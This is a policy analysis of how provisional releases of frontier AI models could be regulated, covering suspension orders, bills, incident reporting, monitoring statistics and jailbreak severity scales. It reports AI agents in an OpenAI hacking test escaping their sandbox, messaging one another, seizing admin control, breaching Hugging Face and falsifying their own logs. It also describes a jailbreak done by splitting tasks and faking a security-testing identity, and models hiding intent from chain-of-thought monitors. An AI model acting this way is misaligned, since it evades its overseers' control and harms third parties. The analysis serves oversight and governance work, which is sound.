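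The secretary can first suspend a model with a provisional order, based on a preliminary view of the evidence. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, unless the danger is too urgent. The order lapses after 45 days at most, and the secretary can't issue another on the same facts. To keep the model suspended, the secretary must make a written finding and issue a final order, which lasts 90 days. Each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at the time.

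The order must also state the conditions for lifting the suspension and, if the developer could fix the problem, describe the fix. The secretary must lift the suspension once those conditions are met or the danger has passed. The developer can ask for this at any time and must get an answer within 14 days. It can also ask for a hearing, at which the secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order.

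If these rules had applied in June, Lutnick couldn't have suspended Fable under them "until further notice". He would have had to describe the danger and explain what Anthropic could do about it. He could also have issued a much narrower order, since section 8 allows restrictions that cover only particular users, uses or means of access, or that apply only when specified safeguards are absent. For example, he could have restricted only Fable's cyber functions until Anthropic installed the new classifier.

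But some of the protections come too late for a case like Fable's. The model was offline for 19 days, and a provisional order could have covered that whole period without the full written finding. Courts could not review a provisional order until a final one was issued, except on constitutional grounds. If the provisional order lapsed, the government would never have to publish it, though Congress would receive a copy within three days. A developer that lost its best customers in those weeks might never get a judge to consider whether the order was justified.

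The bill would probably make any suspension of Fable harder to justify, because the public evidence concerned minor software flaws that weaker models could also find, which are far less serious than a billion-dollar disaster. But the word "imminent" may be a weaker limit than it appears, because the bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending". A secretary could therefore argue that the risk is already present even if any attack is years away.

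Section 8 would be the only way for the federal government to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over any other restriction based on that risk. The Commerce Department might still use export controls, citing concern about foreign military intelligence, one of the grounds for the June letter. A court would then have to determine the department's real reason, which would be difficult if the letter gave none.

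A suspension also has less effect on open-weight models. It covers modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, but it binds only the developer, connected companies and people who knowingly act with them. Someone who had already downloaded the weights could keep using them independently.

### From the June draft to the FRONTIER Act

On 4 June, Obernolte and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan published the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page draft that covered safety as well as subjects such as workforce training. Its sponsors later split it up and put the safety provisions into the FRONTIER Act. The original draft already included the idea of outside assessors. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* lists independent verification organisations among the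 defined terms.

Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would have required large developers, defined as those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, to publish safety frameworks explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. The later bill adds a spending criterion and sets a much lower revenue threshold, so it would cover a company that has spent billions on training but has hardly sold anything yet.

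The draft would also have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years. Brad Carson, who heads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called this a "generational mistake" because it would stop states from dealing with new harms. The Alliance for Secure AI, another safety group, liked the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but thought the draft offered too little protection to justify overriding state laws.

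The FRONTIER Act keeps a version of this restriction, limited to disclosure, auditing and incident reporting on catastrophic risk, but drops the three-year limit. The *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, lists the laws the bill targets as those of California, New York and Illinois. The bill defines auditing to include any requirement that a developer obtain approval as a condition of releasing a model, if the requirement concerns catastrophic risk. A state therefore could not set up its own provisional release scheme for frontier models to address catastrophic risk. It could still regulate how hospitals or employers use them, and Utah's pilots show that states can learn from trying such schemes.

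### Who may say no

Anthropic's draft would allow suspension in fewer cases. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, which is based on Politico's 16 October report, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. The Commerce Department would present its evidence to the federal district court in Washington, and only a judge could order a suspension. Every other federal agency and official would lose the power to suspend a model.

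Under Anthropic's proposal, as reported, independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically check developers and their models. Developers could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have to report it within 72 hours of completing its assessment. The FRONTIER Act has a better rule, because its 72 hours start when the assessor reaches its conclusion about the risk. Under Anthropic's version, an evaluator that spotted a serious danger in the first week of a two-month assessment could wait until the end to tell the government.

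Anthropic told Reuters that the bill reflects its *Advanced AI Framework*, published earlier in the year. The company said the aim was to let the government "block or deter dangerous deployments of the most powerful models", with testing, openness about the results and independent evaluation. The bill would subject developers to more oversight than they face now, and it would also protect Anthropic from a repeat of the events of June. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, one of the lawyers who surveyed older statutes for use against frontier models, called the draft "pretty reasonable". He said it was more than other frontier developers had done, but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

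The Senate draft might go further than either. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the government could stop the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and that a company could challenge the decision in federal court. Developers would also have a duty of care, which would require them to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. This duty would apply before and after launch, so it might fill some of the gaps between formal reviews. But a developer couldn't easily tell in advance how much testing would satisfy it.

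John Thune, the Senate majority leader, was negotiating the bill with Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. They had not published a text by mid-September and were still arguing over who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers must work with government experts. Gottheimer takes a similar view, and said at an event in November that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. This is a serious objection to the private assessors in the FRONTIER Act, at least for cyber and weapons risks, because a private firm may have no way to test a model against classified attack methods.

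Some bills address only part of the problem. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced by Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran in July, would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of systems it considered capable of catastrophic harm, according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. Developers would have to maintain ways to suspend or shut down their most advanced systems, which could include cutting off users, as WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) explains. This requirement may be more useful than the shutdown power if it makes developers build the selective controls that Anthropic lacked in June.

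Gottheimer and Lawler also announced a Stop Rogue AI Act in September, under which the government's standards institute would write guidelines on tracking AI agents and monitoring what they do. That could help with monitoring, but it doesn't set terms for release. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar planned a bill that would permanently ban "superintelligence", which would rule out provisional release whatever evidence a developer later produced.

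### Where drug-style approval fits badly

A provisional tier would have to be part of an approval system, and Carpenter and Ezell doubt that the FDA's would work for frontier AI if lawmakers copied it unchanged. They cite the difficulty of defining the product, deep uncertainty about its harms, risks that can spread, and the number of organisations involved in building and using a model.

The bills address the first problem by requiring a new report or review after a substantial modification. This is sensible, but the FRONTIER Act leaves the detailed criteria to regulators. Developers update hosted models often, and a small change in instructions or tools can make a model much better at a dangerous task. A developer could exploit criteria that are too loose by getting a less dangerous version of a model through review and then improving it in small steps, while criteria that are too strict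 would make the NSA spend its 30 days checking trivial changes.

Uncertainty about harms is harder to handle, because the FRONTIER Act calls for assessors to weigh risks that nobody can fully list. A provisional tier could depend on a narrower question, such as whether outside testers can get past the biology safeguards within a fixed number of hours. This test would miss harms nobody had thought of, but two laboratories could check each other's results.

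Limiting a release to a few customers does less to contain harm when the risks can spread. A bad drug harms only the patients who take it, but a model that can break into networks can do damage far beyond its customers. A small release still helps because fewer people can misuse the model and the developer can watch them more closely, but it doesn't set a firm limit on the harm.

The bills mostly regulate developers, but the companies that build products on developers' models have much of the evidence of harm. The FRONTIER Act doesn't require those companies to report what they find. It lets members of the public report critical safety incidents, but the department only has to review reports from developers.

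### Building a provisional tier from the bills

Most of the parts for a provisional tier are already in the bills. The table shows how they could be put together.

| Part | What the bills already offer | What would have to change |
|---|---|---|
| Standard at entry | An NSA review lasting up to 60 days | Officials publish the minimum results for a limited launch |
| Limits on use | Suspensions can cover particular users, uses or missing safeguards | The same limits become conditions of launch |
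| Monitoring | 72-hour incident reports; seven-day reports when a finding no longer holds | The duties apply from the first day, with regular usage data |
| Confirmatory evidence | Officials can order an assessment to reproduce or check earlier findings | The developer agrees the study and its due date before launch |
| Expiry | 90-day suspensions that end without a new finding | The time limit applies to the release, and the developer has to justify renewal |

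Under a provisional tier, the model whose biological tests were unfinished on 30 April could launch for 90 days to customers whose identity the developer had checked. A safety classifier would block the biology questions that testers hadn't finished assessing. The NSA would complete its tests, and an independent laboratory would try to get past the classifier. If the results were good, the developer could widen access. Otherwise, the permission would end on 29 July unless officials renewed it for a stated reason.

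This would give the government more time without keeping the model entirely off the market. Testers could also plausibly collect the missing evidence in three months, whereas a trial of the model's effect on the world would probably take longer. Ninety days may be too long or too short for other questions, so officials should set the date by how long the study will take. They would also need to ensure that developers don't lose permission because the government's testers were late. One option is for the agency to grant a short extension under the same limits and publicly explain why, rather than automatically allowing a full release.

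The confirmatory duty is the hardest part to add, because the bills mostly provide for repeated checks. An assessment of a company's safeguards every six months can be useful but never answer the question that was open when a particular model launched. The developer and the reviewer would have to write down that question before launch and decide which answer would end the permission.

Developers do not legally need permission to release a model today, so they would probably object to any tier that requires it, even though such a tier would burden them less than waiting for a complete review. The argument for accepting the requirement is stronger if officials would otherwise use their current powers without published standards, as they did in June.

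The bills would also need changes to work together. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would bar other federal rules from restricting or placing conditions on a launch because of imminent catastrophic risk, unless they expressly referred to section 8. If Congress passed both bills unchanged, a developer could argue that an NSA recommendation based on such a risk was unenforceable. The same argument could defeat the conditions of a provisional release, so Congress would have to write an exception for them.

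## What can monitoring after release detect?

A 90-day permission to release a frontier model is of little use unless someone can tell by the end whether the model has done harm. Because a hosted model handles millions of uses, its developer can often spot a common problem within hours. Rare and severe harm is much harder to find, partly because several organisations each hold part of the evidence.

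### Who holds the data

| Data | Who holds it | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage logs | The developer, or the cloud or software company that passes on the customer's requests | What people asked and what the model did | What the user did next |
| Classifier alerts | Usually the developer | Requests that resemble known misuse | New techniques, and misuse that looks like ordinary work |
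| User reports | The developer, sometimes a regulator | Bad answers that users notice | Deliberate misuse, which the user won't report |
| Outside researchers' findings | The researchers, until they tell the developer or publish | Jailbreaks and other weaknesses | How often anyone exploits them |
| Incident reports | The developer, then a government office | Serious harm that someone has linked to a model | Harm that nobody has linked to a model |
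| Measures of harm in the world | Hospitals, police, insurers, statistical agencies | Whether a kind of harm is rising | Whether AI caused the rise |

Suppose a criminal uses a model to write a convincing email, and a hospital clerk opens the attachment. The developer has the request, the hospital has the locked computers and the police have a complaint, but none of them can see that the three are connected. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that the European Commission also thinks early signs of an incident are often scattered, and may disappear before the developer learns of it. The Commission therefore wants developers to keep records continuously.

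Some incident data are public. The AI Incident Database links 12 reports, including statements from the companies, to its entry on the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents. These records help people study known cases, but people can't use them to calculate a rate of harm because they leave out unpublished incidents and don't show how often a model is used.

### What developers find and publish

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish threat reports, which describe misuse they have found and the accounts they have closed. OpenAI disrupted more than 40 networks between February 2024, when it began these reports, and October 2025. In November 2025 Anthropic described a spying campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude's coding tool against about 30 organisations and broke into a few of them. It got past the safeguards by splitting the attack into small,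 innocent-looking tasks and claiming to be a security firm testing its clients' defences. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September and spent ten days working out how far it went.

A developer can detect skilled attackers from its logs, though in this case some of the attacks had already succeeded. The reports can't show how much a developer misses because they list only what it caught, so forty networks might be nearly all of those operating or one in fifty.

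Developers also study ordinary use. Anthropic's Clio, described in December 2024, is meant to do this without staff reading people's conversations. An AI model summarises each conversation and leaves out identifying details. The system then groups similar summaries and names each group, and staff see only groups above a minimum size. Anthropic used Clio to find networks of accounts that were producing spam through requests that had looked harmless individually.

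Clio's minimum cluster size protects privacy, but it also removes unusual conversations. Clio could show that many people ask about tax but would omit a single conversation about growing a pathogen. To find it, the developer needs an alert tied to an account, and probably a person to read the conversation.

Logs work better for measuring common problems. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, so that is over a million people. The figure is useful for deciding where to improve the model, but without a comparison group it doesn't show whether talking to ChatGPT made those people safer or less safe.

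### What developers must report

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) contains the main European rules on monitoring frontier models. The code is voluntary, and developers can show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Developers that sign the code commit to monitor their models after launch, run light-touch evaluations, and track and report incidents, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The code's suggested methods include anonymous reporting channels, rewards for people who find flaws, watching public forums for signs of misuse, and logging that protects privacy.

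Before launch, a signatory must also give the EU's AI Office a report on the model's risks and safeguards, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). Officials can later compare what the developer expected with what happened.

The code's deadline for a first incident report depends on the harm. A developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The Commission published a standard form for these reports in November 2025, according to MLex (2025). A standard form makes it easier to compare developers.

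California's law on frontier models, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, according to the statute as reproduced by Counsel Stack. New York's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours. That period can start as soon as the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, according to the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026). In both states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Illinois has also enacted incident-reporting rules, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

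California's definition of an incident matters more than its deadline. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists four kinds:

- theft of, tampering with or unauthorised access to a model's weights that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, with the same thresholds for casualties and damage as in the FRONTIER Act;
- loss of control over a model that causes death or injury;
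- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Legislators had narrowed some of these to cases of actual harm to win over opponents, so a developer whose most capable model has just been stolen need not report the theft as a critical safety incident until someone gets hurt. A warning would be most useful before then. The EU code is better here because its five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches covers stolen weights whether or not anyone is injured. New York also counts deception by a model, with the same exception for tests, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

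Members of the public can also report incidents through the online portal that developers use (Cal OES, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*). California's office must review developers' reports but does not have to review the public's. All the reports are exempt from public records law. Other developers will learn about incidents mainly from anonymised annual summaries, which begin in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York.

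Confidentiality may make developers franker, and publishing a detailed report on a new jailbreak could teach people to use it. But a hospital that has built software on the affected model might wait a year for a summary that doesn't name the model. An office could avoid this by privately warning the organisations at risk, since both laws let it pass reports to other government bodies and neither requires it to hide the danger from everyone else.

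No federal statute had overridden these state laws by late November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The FRONTIER Act would have limited what states can require on incident reporting, but according to a summary that Lori Trahan published on 19 November, more protective state rules would stand.

### How many uses before the monitor sees anything

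If a model has handled n uses and nobody has seen a harmful event, the 95% upper bound on the rate of such events is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It assumes that each use independently has the same probability p of causing a harmful event, so the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)^n. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is roughly −3.

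| Uses with no harmful event | 95% upper bound on the rate | Events a day at that rate, with 100 million uses a day |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 300 |
| 100 million | 3 in 100 million | 3 |

Ten thousand uses without a harmful event would be reassuring for a system that one hospital uses, but for a popular assistant that record is compatible with 30,000 harmful events a day. The true number may be much lower, or zero.

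The rule also assumes that the monitor detects every event. If events occur at a rate of p per use and the monitor detects only a share s of them, the first detection takes about 1/(ps) uses on average. With p at one in a million and s at 20%, that is 5 million uses, by which time about five events will have occurred and four will have been missed. A 95% chance of detecting at least one event requires about 15 million uses.

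If each event has a probability s of being caught, an average of 1/s events will occur up to and including the first catch, no matter how many people use the model. A small release therefore doesn't reduce the average number of events before a problem is noticed, and noticing it takes longer. But fewer events occur while the developer fixes the problem. If the fix takes a week and one use in a million causes an event, a model with 100 million uses a day will cause about 700 more events, while a model with 50,000 uses a day will probably cause none.

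Permission for a small release may expire before the monitor detects anything. At 50,000 uses a day, a 90-day release produces 4.5 million uses. With the same p and s, there is about a 41% chance that the monitor catches nothing, even though four or five events have probably occurred. Officials who widened access because of the clean record would be making a mistake. The customers in a limited release are also more trustworthy than the public, so their record is weak evidence of what the public would do with the model.

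All of this depends on s, which developers rarely publish. Testers can estimate it by sending known harmful requests from ordinary-looking accounts and counting how many the monitor catches. Comparing two separate monitors also gives an estimate. Suppose a classifier finds 40 cases of misuse and outside investigators find 20, with five cases on both lists. The classifier caught a quarter of the investigators' cases. If the two methods are independent, it probably caught about a quarter of all cases, so the total would be about 160. The real total could be higher, because an attacker careful enough to escape one monitor may well escape the other.

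A developer can raise s by making its classifier more sensitive, but this also produces more false alarms. If the classifier wrongly flags one harmless use in 1,000, it will produce about 5,000 false alarms over the 5 million uses it takes to catch one real event. Reviewers who have dismissed several thousand false alarms may also dismiss the real one.

### Where the arithmetic breaks down

Uses are no longer independent once a jailbreak spreads. A model might go through 100 million uses without a harmful event because nobody has found the right wording. Once someone posts that wording on a forum, thousands of people may try it the same day, and the earlier record won't have predicted this. The number of serious attempts is more informative than the number of uses. If only 200 of those 100 million uses were determined attempts to get help with a weapon, and all of them failed, the upper bound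 on the success rate is 3/200, or 1.5%.

AI agents can also learn from each other. In OpenAI's July break-in, one agent found exposed passwords and other credentials and posted them on an improvised message board, where later agents could use them. So although hundreds of agents attacked the same company, their attacks were not independent trials.

Some harms appear months later and far from the platform, and public statistics on them are noisy. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received about 880,000 complaints in 2023 and 860,000 in 2024. If AI had raised complaints by 1%, the extra 9,000 or so would have been hidden by the overall fall of 20,000. Statistics are more useful for detecting distinctive harms, such as the rare clotting disorder among people who had received the Johnson and Johnson vaccine, than for detecting AI-written fraud, which usually looks like any other fraud.

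Monitoring by counting harms is also unacceptable when a single event could be catastrophic. Missing four events before catching the fifth might be tolerable if each is a wrongly renewed blood-pressure prescription, but not if each is an attack that could kill thousands. In such cases, the monitor has to look for preparations and failed attempts, which are more common. If there are 1,000 attempts for each success, a monitor that catches 20% of attempts should catch about 200 before the first success, though these will tend to be the clumsier attempts.

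Finally, s may be lowest for the behaviour that matters most. A model that can tell a test from real use might also behave well where it expects someone to be watching. Developers try to detect this by reading a model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a task before acting. But OpenAI researchers found in 2025 that when they trained a model to avoid expressing bad intentions in its chain of thought, it could keep misbehaving and hide the intention. A developer that monitors the chain of thought therefore has to be careful about using it for training.

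### Privacy, and models nobody can watch

Better monitoring usually means keeping more of people's conversations and letting someone read a few of them. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, their marriages and their employers' secrets. Data that a developer keeps for safety can also be used for other purposes. In May 2025 a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations, including many that users had deleted, as possible evidence in a copyright case.

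Anthropic kept Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days, which is a reasonable compromise for spotting jailbreaks but could be too short for investigating an attack discovered after six months. A developer could keep data longer for flagged accounts only, but that won't help if the monitor missed the account. Some business customers also pay for services that store no data, so the developer may know least about some of its heaviest users.

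Open-weight models avoid these privacy problems when people run them on their own computers, because nobody else sees the conversation. For the same reason, the developer gets no alerts and nobody can calculate 3/n. The developer may know how many times people downloaded the model, but a student might use one download for an afternoon and a company might use another for three years.

Monitoring of open models therefore relies on outsiders, who may test the models in laboratories or find criminals' discussions of them or malicious software that contains instructions to a particular model. Cloud companies that host open models for customers could add some usage data, but careful attackers would avoid a service that keeps records, so the data would mostly cover other users.

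### Harm before release

The July 2026 break-in shows that a model can cause harm before it has any users. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. The agents got out of the isolated test environment, searched the internet for material that might help them pass, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, most of the activity came from a research model the company never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved.

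There had been signs for two months. In May, agents started leaving messages for each other in an internal software store, and some of them reached the internet. An internal team noticed some of this activity. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that a security tool raised an alert on 27 June, and that staff on call traced it to the agents but decided the test could continue. On 5 July, after another alert, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of the software store. OpenAI took the store offline, tightened its controls and resumed the hacking tests on 7 July.

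The next day agents were on the internet again, and between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack without OpenAI's help, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day.

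OpenAI's tools had issued two alerts before the attack, so the weakness was mostly in how people responded. The share s has to include that response, because an alert doesn't protect anyone if staff wrongly dismiss it. OpenAI acknowledges in its report that some early signs could have led to a faster response.

California's reporting duty didn't help either. At a hearing in August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. Nobody had died or been injured. KQED reported that the law also excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but this is less clear, because the exclusion covers tests designed to elicit deception of the developer and OpenAI meant this one to measure hacking. Mission Local reports that agents falsified parts of their own activity logs, so a lawyer could argue that the fourth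 kind of incident applied, but would still have to show that the deception demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

Outsiders know as much as they do because OpenAI published its own account and let in investigators from two AI research organisations, METR and Redwood Research. Three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI, according to METR (2026). At the company's request, they agreed not to examine how effective its safeguards had been or how well it had responded, Mission Local reported. So they could explain a good deal about the agents' behaviour but didn't assess why the test kept running after the June alert.

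### Monitoring from the first internal use

One reply is that monitoring should start when a developer first uses a model internally. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, similarly argues in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (2026) that safeguards must cover risky non-public uses of advanced models as well as public releases. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, OpenAI now wants the state to require monitoring during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another company's security and expose that company's confidential information.

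Internal monitoring raises fewer privacy problems than monitoring after release, since most of the activity comes from the developer's own tests. False alarms also do less harm, because no customer loses service if a test stops for an hour. A developer can therefore stop a test automatically whenever an agent connects to a forbidden network, and investigate afterwards.

This would be better than relying on staff to react in time. The attack on Hugging Face involved more than 17,000 automated actions, many of them within hours. In its blog post on the incident, OpenAI concluded that safeguards have to act as fast as the agents. It has also increased its monitoring of agents' chains of thought and tool use, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

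OpenAI claims in its technical report that the safeguards on its public products would have identified the incident as unsafe. If so, the company could have left them running in the test to raise alerts without blocking anything. Detecting hacking would not be quite enough, because every agent in a hacking test is supposed to hack and would be flagged. The monitor also has to check whether the agents are attacking the target they were given.

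Outsiders would still depend on the developer to tell them what it finds. Large developers already have to send California summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months, and New York will require the same. A quarterly summary is too slow for an attack that lasts three days. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, says California needs to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. A sensible first step would be to require a prompt report whenever a model gets out of its test environment, even if no one is hurt. Such a rule would have required OpenAI to file a report in May.

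## Who should decide when a provisional release ends, and by what rules?

Monitoring protects people only if someone is required to act on the results. OpenAI's staff received an alert two weeks before their agents attacked Hugging Face, and decided the test could continue. A provisional release needs rules, written before launch, for who decides after such an alert and what happens if nobody decides in time.

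### Five endings

| Ending | When it fits | What users notice |
|---|---|---|
| Full release | The missing evidence has arrived and is good | The limits disappear |
| Extension | The study is late for a good reason and nothing alarming has happened | Nothing, except a new end date |
| Narrower access | The danger comes from one function or one group of users | Some people or some requests lose access |
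| Suspension | The danger may be serious and someone has to check | Access stops for a fixed time |
| Withdrawal | The evidence is bad and no repair is in sight | The model goes, with notice if possible |

Narrower access and suspension can be temporary, so a release may go through both before it reaches one of the other endings. De Mooy proposes a similar closed list of outcomes for reviews before launch, and wants officials to give written reasons for each outcome, tied to published standards. A closed list would also be useful after launch because it would rule out restrictions that last "until further notice".

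Of the possible endings, narrower access deserves the most preparation because it lets officials act early without doing much damage. According to *Deployment Corrections* (2023), a paper on responding to incidents with frontier models, the developer of a hosted model can restrict particular users, capabilities, or uses, limit how often people send requests, or shut the model down. If a jailbreak takes hundreds of attempts, a daily limit on requests might make it impractical. If the jailbreak works only when the model runs as an agent with access to other software, the developer could turn off that access and leave the chatbot running. *Deployment Corrections* argues that developers will be readier to act as a precaution if they can take small, targeted steps, since customers and shareholders will resist anything bigger.

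### Who has to prove what, and what silence means

Suppose a permit requires that testers get past a model's safeguards in no more than 1% of attempts, and they succeed three times in 300. The measured rate is 1%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 0.2% to 2.9%. Neither the developer nor the agency can show whether the true rate is within the limit, so whichever of them has the burden of proof loses, as Makena's owner eventually did.

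The developer should bear the burden of proof when the permission is due to end, because it promised the evidence and controls most of the data. The agency should have to justify ending the permission early, because customers have relied on the planned end date. But the proof it needs should depend on how severe the action is. A credible report might justify a three-day suspension, while a three-month suspension would require test results that another laboratory has reproduced.

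The harder case is when the agency doesn't decide by the deadline. De Mooy wants a model to go ahead by default if a review before launch runs out of time. At the end of a provisional release, the same default would give the model full approval because the agency missed a deadline. Immediate expiry would instead be unfair to a developer that had submitted everything on time to an agency that hadn't read it.

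Under American administrative law, if the holder of a federal licence for a continuing activity applies for renewal in time, the old licence stays in force until the agency decides. This protects the holder, but some water pollution permits have run for years past their expiry dates because regulators were behind. For an AI model, if the developer applied in time, the permission could continue under its old limits for one fixed period, such as 30 days, and then end. If the developer hadn't applied, the permission would end on the original date. If the agency still hadn't decided, the developer could ask a court to order a decision, though it might not get the order within 30 days.

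### Triggers that two people would read the same way

Some reviews should start on a set date, and others when a specified event occurs. "A serious jailbreak" is too vague to define such an event, because Anthropic and the Commerce Department could look at the same jailbreak in June and disagree completely about how serious it was.

In July 2026 Anthropic published a draft scale for rating cyber jailbreaks from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), with each level several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score four things:

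- capability gain, or how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have;
- breadth, or how many different kinds of attack it works for;
- ease of weaponisation, or how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack;
- discoverability, or how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique.

If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0. Otherwise the assessors add up the scores to find a minimum level, which they can raise, for example, if the jailbreak produced one exceptionally dangerous result or if nobody can fix the weakness soon.

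Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. At that time, a jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw would have scored highly because no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

Amazon's finding about Fable 5 would also rate CJS-0 if Anthropic's tests were right, since weaker models could do everything described in the report. An agreed scale would therefore have given the two sides a result to check in June. But Anthropic drafted the scale and stood to gain from it. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* makes this complaint, although it agrees that the jailbreak was minor.

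In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google DeepMind, released its own version of Anthropic's idea. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* describes four measures very similar to Anthropic's, each scored from zero to three. A jailbreak gets the top score for capability gain if it makes the model about as capable of cyberattacks as it would be without safeguards. The Forum invited comments until 21 December and advised people not to rely on the framework before then.

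Both scales would need changes before a permit could depend on them. In Anthropic's version, a jailbreak that scores 4 for capability gain and 0 on the other three measures gets the same total as one that scores 1 on all four, though the first might be far more dangerous. Assessors could correct this by raising the level, but the result would then depend on their judgement again. The Forum's version partly avoids the problem by using capability gain to set both a minimum and a maximum for the final rating.

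A jailbreak's discoverability can also change suddenly. Under Anthropic's draft, a technique that a trusted researcher keeps confidential can score zero for discoverability, but it gets the full score if someone posts it on a forum. A permit should therefore require the developer to prepare for the technique to become public as soon as it confirms the jailbreak, whatever the current score.

The moving baseline is the biggest difficulty, because an attacker whom one model refuses can try a less protected one. The research nonprofit FAR.AI tested each of four leading models with 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided ones. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), its press release, reports that a universal jailbreak cost about $58 to find on Grok 4.5 and $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found none on Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol after spending the equivalent of more than $14,200.

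So if Grok is capable enough to give the same help, its weak safeguards lower the score of a jailbreak of Fable. This makes sense for choosing a response, because suspending Fable would achieve little. But if every permit used this baseline, all the developers' safeguards could get worse together without setting off any trigger. One solution is to use the launch-day baseline to decide whether to start a review, and the current baseline to decide how drastic the response should be.

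FAR.AI's definition of a universal jailbreak is easier to turn into a rule, because it requires success on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. Two laboratories using the same requests should get similar counts, but the result depends on how hard they search. FAR.AI combined publicly documented techniques, whereas the UK's AI Security Institute develops its own. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that the institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours. The institute also developed a jailbreak for single exchanges with Fable 5 within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days, although Anthropic said at the end of June that nobody had found a universal one for that model. A permit that ended whenever skilled testers found any universal jailbreak might not last a week, so the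 trigger should also require a real gain in capability.

According to Kumari in *Explained*, Microsoft prefers to judge severity by consequences, such as whether someone gained unauthorised access to data. That is a good test for an agent connected to a company's systems, because the same jailbreak could be harmless in one product and disastrous in another. But the test requires someone to be harmed first, so a permit needs one trigger based on the jailbreak technique and another based on harm.

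Someone other than the developer should decide whether a jailbreak meets the trigger. CNAS wants CAISI and the NSA to run a standing process for receiving reports, reproducing each jailbreak, testing it on other companies' models and rating it. The government could then do anything from asking for a repair to cutting off public access. CNAS would also rate depth, meaning whether a jailbreak works for one answer or throughout a long task. Depth would be a useful addition to Anthropic's scale, since a jailbreak that fails after one reply helps an attacker much less.

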